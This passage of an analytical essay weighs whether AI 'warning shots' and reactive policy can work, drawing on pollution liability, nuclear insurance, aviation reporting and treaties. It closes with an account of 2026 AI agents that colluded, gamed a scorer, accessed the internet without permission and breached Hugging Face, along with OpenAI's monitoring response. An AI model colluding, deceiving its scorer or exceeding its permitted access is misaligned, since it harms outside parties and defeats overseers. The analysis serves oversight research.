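| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | People had not already allowed for it | Yes | Doubtful |
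| Attributed | People believe AI was involved | Unlikely | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Response ready | Someone has a workable policy prepared | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would be terrifying, and AI already helps more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens. But a pandemic might occupy governments completely while AI companies carried on much as before, so it may not serve as a timely warning. It would also be hard to trace to AI. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even of the 1918 influenza. Even if investigators proved that someone had made the pathogen, it might carry no sign that AI had helped.

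The developer's records could provide the missing evidence, but companies tend to keep conversations for long only if a filter has marked them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to block the attacker may also have failed to mark the conversation. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or run a published model on private computers and leave the developer with no records.

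Even with proof that AI contributed to a pandemic, people might not turn against it. Researchers would be using AI to design vaccines and treatments, and governments would have a reason to buy more of it. A sensible response to the pandemic, such as AI-assisted screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could increase support for AI development.

An attack on infrastructure is easier to trace, because the speed of AI agents is visible in the evidence and their developer may notice the misuse. How strongly people react depends more on how much the attack disrupts their daily lives than on how skilled it is. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched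 the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

But people have been expecting attacks like these for years, and may get used to them as they become more frequent. AI companies can also argue that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, as Anthropic did in 2025 after attackers used its model Claude. If a hostile country were responsible, the public would probably blame that country and demand better weapons.

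Success looks improbable because an event has to meet all eight conditions on the list. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, only 17% of candidate events would meet them all. But there may be several candidates. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* includes a guess that there will be between zero and ten warning shots. At 17% each, the chance that at least one works is 31% with two candidates and 84% with ten. Both figures are probably too high, since later events are less surprising and people can learn to ignore warnings after one fails.

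Gradual progress therefore raises *w*, because it makes early failures more likely, but lowers *a*, because each failure is a small step beyond the last and people adapt instead of reacting. A sudden jump in ability would be more shocking but might leave no time to respond.

The backlash condition is stricter than reactive tools need. The framework's goal is for a warning to stop AI development, which probably does require public hostility to AI. A rule that developers must keep records for investigators, or report stolen model weights, requires much less. Legislators could pass such a rule after an infrastructure attack while remaining enthusiastic about AI. The framework is therefore better evidence against waiting for a disaster to halt AI development than against learning from incidents in general.

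### Preparing people to recognise a warning

A warning shot would make some politically difficult policies easier to propose. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that governments are often reactive by design and find it hard to justify rules against abstract technical risks. After an incident, advocates can ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened, and it may become possible to discuss pauses or mandatory oversight for the first time.

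Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the rescue that people expect from warning shots may never come. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some might argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

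Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She gives her own response to ChatGPT as an example. She had already thought about how soon a machine might use language as people do and what that would imply, and when she saw it happen she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause. Her view is compatible with the condition that a warning must be unexpected, because someone can think an event unlikely and still have decided beforehand what it would show.

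One commenter on her post quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern's reaction to Bing Chat's behaviour in 2023. Gwern expects early failures to look amateurish, or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. After a near miss, people can decide that disaster was frighteningly close, or that the danger was overblown because nothing happened. Some people have concluded from the near misses of the Cold War that nuclear war was never likely, and they still ask for a "real" warning shot. On this view, an event is a warning shot only if people conclude that it was one. The NASA and hurricane experiments support this, since the lesson participants took from a near miss depended on how they interpreted it.

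*If Anyone Builds It* gives a political reason to prepare for a warning shot. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. A small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments were ready to propose one. But a disaster can help anyone who has a plan ready, including a company that wants fewer restrictions on defensive AI, whether or not the plan addresses the cause.

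Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a serious failure. After the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a warning could convince everyone that there was a problem but leave them unable to fix it. They would then have to stop or restrict the technology, which is harder to agree on than repairing it.

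*Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that political groups now get such different information that after a warning shot they may not agree on what happened, let alone on what to do about it.

Another argument from 2026 is that governments don't need a disaster to take AI risk seriously. Politicians could usually wait for other kinds of accident before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, and once they understand this, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But they responded by racing to build them, and although the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament after World War II, they never agreed on the terms. Leaders who recognize the danger of AI may also see its value as a weapon.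 The argument gives good reason to think that governments can pay attention to AI risk without a disaster, but they may not respond with restraint.

### Cotra's judgment on the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She was speaking for herself, not for her employer or the other investigators. In the best-known cases from six months earlier, single AI agents had cheated by editing tests or finding hidden answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects to deceive the program that scored them. She judged that the July behavior was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover, in which the agents would first gain control of the company that built them.

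Cotra expected that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She did not predict a takeover by then. Agents in such an operation might weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to agents, those in the operation might come to control its AI development, at a time when governments and armies also depended on its systems.

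She doubted there would be another warning this clear, because the agents in July had made little effort to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, although their methods also affected records that human investigators would read. Later agents could conceal themselves better, and companies could play down what they found. This repeats the argument about biding time, now with evidence that AI agents will cooperate and tamper with records when it helps them.

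"More than half of the way" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It also assumes that one large jump in behaviour will be followed by another. Cheating a scorer is different from seeking control of a company, and one reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. An agent can still do great damage in pursuit of a narrow goal, but one whose only goal is to pass today's test has little reason to stay hidden for months.

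### How much weight to give these judgments

Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament assigned an average probability of 9.7% to AI achievements that later happened, and experts in the relevant fields assigned 24.6%.

These misses suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves, which is a reason to expect less time between a warning and a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about whether forecasters also misjudge AI's motives or how governments will respond. After eight weeks of discussion, both groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could summarise the other side's arguments well, but the worried group's median estimate of existential risk was still 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of their main disagreements was about how well society would respond to danger.

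Many of the people who write about warning shots also campaign for a halt to AI development, which gives them a reason to discourage waiting. Their arguments may still be sound, and a pandemic would be hard to trace to AI no matter who made the point. But their overall pessimism deserves less weight than the individual steps in their arguments. AI researchers can better judge whether weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones succeed than what a legislature will do afterwards. The laws and safety practices that followed disasters in other industries are better evidence of how legislatures will respond than a forecast is.

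## What liability, incident reporting and disasters achieved in other industries

For decades, governments have made companies pay for accidents, collected reports of near misses and monitored products for side effects, and researchers have studied the results. The best studies of liability concern pollution. They are relevant to AI because many polluters, like AI developers, could not pay for the worst damage they might cause.

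### Liability for polluters who cannot pay

Congress passed Superfund, the US law on toxic sites, in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old dump at Love Canal in New York State. The law makes polluters pay for cleanups even after a site has closed. Cleaning up a priority site costs $43 million on average, and some cleanups cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of each claim, according to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020).

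Many states passed similar laws, some with strict liability and some without. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) compared accidental pollution releases under the different rules and found that strict liability made them rarer and less severe. But in strict-liability states, smaller firms were associated with more releases, perhaps because risky work had moved to companies with little to lose. Austin and Alberini's 2001 working paper of the same title found the benefit only after allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which liability rule a state chooses. If states with the most spills are the most likely to adopt strict liability, a simple comparison will make the rule look useless. The correction is reasonable, but the result is fragile because it depends on that correction.

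The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a cleaner test. Some federal appeals courts had made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary, while others were more lenient. The ruling limited this liability to parents that had run the polluting plant themselves. This gave parents new protection in the stricter courts' regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent.

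Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste onto land than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while output and employment hardly changed. Most of the extra pollution came from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of the judgment-proof firm predicts.

This is good evidence that companies respond to liability they may not face for many years, so premise 2 of the objection (that reactive tools take effect only after harm) is wrong about ordinary pollution. The 5–9% effect is modest, but the ruling removed only one part of the companies' liability, so it does not measure liability's full effect.

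### Compulsory insurance

Small oil drillers in Texas could once escape the cost of a polluting well by going bankrupt. A law passed in 2001 required every driller to post a bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the driller does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

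Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to find out what the rule did. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule would reach them. Boomhower's online appendix gives these results:

| Outcome | Change after the law |
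|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | Rose from 17% to 28% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | Stayed at 7% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Fell by 22–24% |
| Well blowouts, adjusted for drilling activity | Fell by 68–69% |
| Wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | Fell by 65% |

Violations by large drillers did not change noticeably. Small drillers improved partly because their practices got better and partly because the firms with the worst records left, with larger companies taking over most of their production. Blowouts probably became rarer, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated reduction shrank to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

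Michigan's experience with underground fuel tanks shows how much insurance pricing matters. In the late 1980s, federal rules required petrol stations to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged safe and dangerous stations the same. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left stations to buy private insurance, which cost less for owners with safer tanks.

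Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after Michigan closed its fund, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. That amounts to over 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years, at an average cleanup cost of about $125,000 each. Owners had replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked. Michigan had expected a worse leak problem than other states when it closed the fund, so leaks were unlikely to have fallen there anyway.

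Both schemes made liability work by requiring firms to meet a condition before they could operate. They are therefore better evidence for compulsory insurance, which is a preventive rule, than for lawsuits alone. They also give a rough idea of how strong deterrence can be. The illustrative 30% in the earlier formula lies between Michigan's 20% and the larger Texas estimates. But insurers had seen thousands of leaking tanks and could pay for any one of them. Liability is much harder to make work for a loss that no insurer has seen or could pay for.

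### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is closer to that case, because serious accidents are rare and could cost more than any operator owns. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might have to pay. Congress gave them one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money is arranged:

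1. The operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes equally, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, the most the industry has to pay for one incident. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond it.

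In exchange for the limit, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. No US accident has exhausted the first layer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, including legal costs. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, cover was already available, and insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left.

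A larger accident would exceed the liability limit. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan has cost more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while liability for a similar US accident at three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Payment would also be slow, because operators don't have to contribute more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take over six years.

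The pool does little to make an individual operator careful, because a company with one reactor would owe about 1% of the pooled money whether its own reactor failed or another company's did. Losing the reactor is a stronger financial reason for care. The pool does, however, give every operator a reason to worry about the safety of the others' reactors.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how insurers and operators police safety at nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that sells the first layer of cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, also inspects plants. Operators must join it to belong to the mutual company that insures their property. When one company ignored the institute's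 warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 analysis of premiums, which implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas an official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

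Insurers have a mixed record with other disasters. Life insurers coped well with COVID-19 because they had long included pandemics in their calculations. Business-interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even when they are unsure of the odds, but fail badly with one they have not considered. An insurer could probably put some price on an AI-assisted cyberattack, but might leave out the kind of failure that turns out to matter most.

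Trout wants a similar scheme for AI, with strict but limited liability for catastrophic events and for events that could easily have become catastrophic. He suggests setting the limit well above what developers own and requiring them to insure up to it. He thinks a limit much above $200 billion would only make developers scale back their work, not take more care. A higher limit may indeed not increase spending on safety, but when nobody knows how to control a danger, scaling back may be the right precaution.

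Nuclear power is a poor test of what liability achieves by itself. Every US reactor has needed a federal licence for as long as the Price-Anderson Act has governed liability, and inspectors from the government, the insurers and the industry all visit the same plants. Nobody can tell from the safety record whether liability, licensing or inspection prevented accidents. The Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors who run its nuclear sites, so taxpayers would pay for an accident there. To deter carelessness by these contractors, Congress relies instead on fines for breaking safety rules and criminal penalties for people who break them knowingly.

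### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. After controllers cleared the plane to approach, the crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA.

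The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove the sender's name, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add the anonymous account to a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

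People report partly because reporting protects them. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. An airline pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, even if nobody else noticed.

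It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA made large airliners carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device and the reporting system both help prevent this kind of crash, so their effects are hard to separate. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety either, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report.

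*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, a 2016 study by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, provides more direct evidence. They analysed the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger. The study is about learning from near misses in general rather than NASA's system, but its findings are consistent with the experiments in which people took comfort from a lucky escape.

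A large collection of reports can also go unused. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined data from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they had come much closer. This data existed before the collision, but the FAA closed the helicopter route only afterward.

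### Vioxx and the limits of drug monitoring

In May 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, found that 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx's label carried a warning about the risk from 2002, but the drug stayed on sale. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

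About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues studied the records of a large health insurer. They estimated in 2005 that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal.

Doctors' reports are good at revealing a side effect that is otherwise rare, but bad at revealing an increase in something common. In the final Vioxx trial, about 1.5 of every 100 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with about 0.8 on a placebo. A doctor who treated 50 such patients for a year would expect to see about 0.75 cases with the drug and 0.4 without it. No doctor could notice that difference, so it took trials and large databases to find the harm.

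Merck withdrew Vioxx nearly four years after the first trial was published, and the delay had more to do with interpreting the risk than with detecting it. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the trials in the order they finished and found that the extra risk of heart attacks was already statistically clear by the end of 2000. Merck had a plausible innocent explanation for the heart attacks, and the drug had $2.5 billion in sales in 2003. In 2007, the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, about two years of sales at the 2003 rate. The prospect of lawsuits had not been enough to make it withdraw the drug earlier.

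Thalidomide shows what a preventive rule can add. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries prescribed it from the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children before its makers withdrew it. In the United States, an official named Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Some American doctors had samples for testing, and the country recorded 17 affected births. After monitoring abroad revealed the harm, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required stricter checks before approval.

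### Learning when one failure may be final

Aviation and medicine could learn from Flight 514 and Vioxx because other flights and other patients came afterwards. Even so, they sometimes learned slowly. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded it worldwide only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

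If a catastrophe could be irreversible, people have to learn how to prevent it from smaller failures. That can work when the small failures have the same cause as the large one and happen much more often. If a hazard produces 85 very close calls for every collision, and the events occur at random, the chance that a close call comes first is 85 in 86, or about 99%. With one close call per collision, the chance is 50%. Investigators at Reagan National could count both kinds of event only because a collision had occurred. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody knows the ratio, or whether today's small failures have the same cause as the catastrophe would.

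Being able to stop a harm matters as much as detecting it. Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days once they decided to, but nobody can withdraw an AI model whose weights are public. Aviation did not have its reporting system until 92 people had died. These industries' methods of learning about harm, including protected reports, independent analysts and searches of large databases, therefore carry over to AI only if governments set them up before the first disaster and give someone the power to halt a system on suspicion.

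### Disasters that produced international rules

A regulator cannot halt a system in another country, so a danger that crosses borders may need a treaty. Governments have sometimes agreed on treaties soon after a shock. The table shows how long they took to agree on a new, legally binding worldwide rule, and how long the rule took to come into force.

| Shock | First new binding rule | Months to agreement | Months to force |
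|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 10 | 12 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None | – | – |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 | 44 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 5 | 6 |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 26 | 51 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | None | – | – |
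| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | None | – | – |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended International Health Regulations | 52 | 68 |

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, which was an obvious gap in international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had experts whom both sides in the Cold War accepted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before the explosion, which gave treaty drafters a starting point.

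The speed of that response is a little misleading, because governments had agreed only to report accidents. A second convention, adopted the same day, covered emergency assistance. Neither set rules for building or running a reactor safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety addressed that subject in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it has no penalties for countries that fall short.

Three Mile Island released little radiation, and none of the harm crossed a border. Other countries studied the accident and changed their training and emergency plans, but saw no need for a treaty. In response to Chernobyl, however, nuclear operators around the world set up an association to inspect one another's plants, and they modelled it on the institute that the US industry had founded after Three Mile Island. A warning can be useful years later even if it seemed to change little at the time. Fukushima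 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan of action at the IAEA.

COVID-19 harmed every country, yet the rules that followed came slowly and were limited. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) cites a later verdict that February 2020 was a "lost month". That month was lost even though governments had revised the binding International Health Regulations after SARS to require faster reporting of outbreaks. Governments did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, and they adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. They left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, for later. The treaty gives the World Health Organization no power to enforce it.

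Shared harm is therefore not enough to make governments agree quickly. They agreed fastest on duties that demanded little of them. Warning a neighbour about radiation requires little sacrifice, and the test ban allowed the nuclear powers to go on testing underground. Sharing vaccines during a pandemic, by contrast, means giving up doses that voters at home want. On this evidence, an AI disaster might quickly lead governments to accept a duty to tell each other when a developer loses control of a system. A treaty that stopped companies from training more powerful systems would require a far greater sacrifice, and none of these shocks produced anything comparable within a year.

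### Acting before mass harm

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that governments can act before a disaster. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The expected harm was mainly skin cancer, most of it decades away. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on production, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Countries have since cut their use of the chemicals it covers by about 98%.

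The ozone hole helped because much of the preparation and support for international limits was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had been preparing negotiations for years. The chemical company DuPont, which had fought regulation for a decade, supported international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade an American administration that generally disliked regulation. AI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, because a company that gives up a more capable model cannot sell its customers a harmless one that does the same job.

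Even this success took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Ozone damage was slow enough to allow for that delay, but a 13-year response to AI might come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

Early nuclear policy went worse, although the danger was better understood. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that only the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis brought about effective treaties. This is mostly right, though public anger about radioactive fallout, which had been building since the 1950s, also contributed to the test ban. The last treaty limiting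 American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, so rules adopted after a scare can also lapse while the danger remains.

Governments made some nuclear agreements without a disaster to prompt them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Few governments were eager to do either. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon that the United States already had. Advanced AI is more like the bomb than like the activities those treaties banned, because leading countries and companies already want it.

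Informal agreement among scientists is weaker still, because one person can break it if no law enforces it. By 2018, most experts thought it was too early to alter the genes of human embryos that would become children. That year a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it, and China made the practice a crime only afterwards.

### What a few chosen cases can show

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are not a fair sample of warnings. Nobody can count the dangers that governments averted quietly, or the warnings that everyone forgot. The table therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI disaster would lead to a new binding rule. Five of its eight shocks led to one, but adding a few more accidents or leaving out a pandemic would change that fraction.

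The explanations are also easier to find after the event. Five conditions seem to have helped: an institution ready to act, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an available solution, and governments with compatible interests. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only eight cases, so someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a missing condition for each failure. Chernobyl happened just as the Soviet leadership was becoming more open, and that coincidence may have mattered as much as the IAEA did.

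A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments sometimes accept costly limits before mass harm occurs, and COVID-19 shows that even a very large disaster doesn't always make them cooperate well. The studies of Texas drillers and Michigan tanks can support stronger conclusions because they compare similar firms or states under different rules, which can't be done for an irreversible catastrophe.

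## How the warning signs of 2026 were noticed and answered

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were training or testing them. The known damage was small, so these incidents are a fair test of early warning. They bear on two terms in the formula for the risk that reactive tools leave, *n* (noticing and reporting a warning) and *a* (acting on it).

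### Two months of signals before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that broke into it were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, but most ran on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives this sequence:

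| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did | Time left before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing | 60 days |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using these messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July outage do not learn what this means | About 6 weeks |
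| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to agents exchanging messages during the hacking test | On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | 14 days |
| July 4–5 | Agents cause an outage, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system | It opens a security incident and rebuilds the system | 6 days |
| July 7 | None | It resumes the tests | 4 days |

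The agents were back on the internet by July 8. From July 11 to 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a new alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to stop the tests. They connected the two events on July 20, and the company admitted its role on July 21.

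OpenAI noticed a problem about six weeks before the breach. The June 27 responders traced the activity to messages between agents, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know that these messages existed or why they mattered. The responders' finding did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

OpenAI was much quicker to report an ordinary software flaw. On July 5, responders found that agents had exploited a flaw in another company's product, and OpenAI told that company the next day. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting such flaws, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that worked together without permission. It has since begun to write one.

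The June 27 decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. Staff expect suspicious network traffic during a hacking test, so they had an innocent explanation for it, like the students who took smoke for steam. They may also have become used to such behaviour. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to OpenAI cites an employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the NASA experiments, in which people who knew of earlier near misses took more risk.

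OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* more bluntly describes the company as having missed several signs and failed to act on them.

### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

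OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read a model's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A detector adjusted to a known case will usually catch that case, so the result is weak evidence about a different kind of failure. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one. An alert on July 9 or 10 would also have been at least the third in two weeks, and testing had continued after the first and resumed after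 the second.

A new rule about stopping may therefore help more than the new monitors. When a severe alert arrives, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With this pre-committed threshold, staff on June 27 would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it, provided that someone had classed the alert as severe.

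On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read them. But responders did not yet know which test was responsible, so OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt the right one.

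False alarms will make the rule hard to keep. When Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour, it found six that had led to break-ins. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would have raised about 141 false alarms, so only 4% of its alerts would have been real. After dozens of false alarms, responders may start dismissing alerts within the 30 minutes. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and OpenAI's claim about July covers only detection.

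### What outside investigators could see

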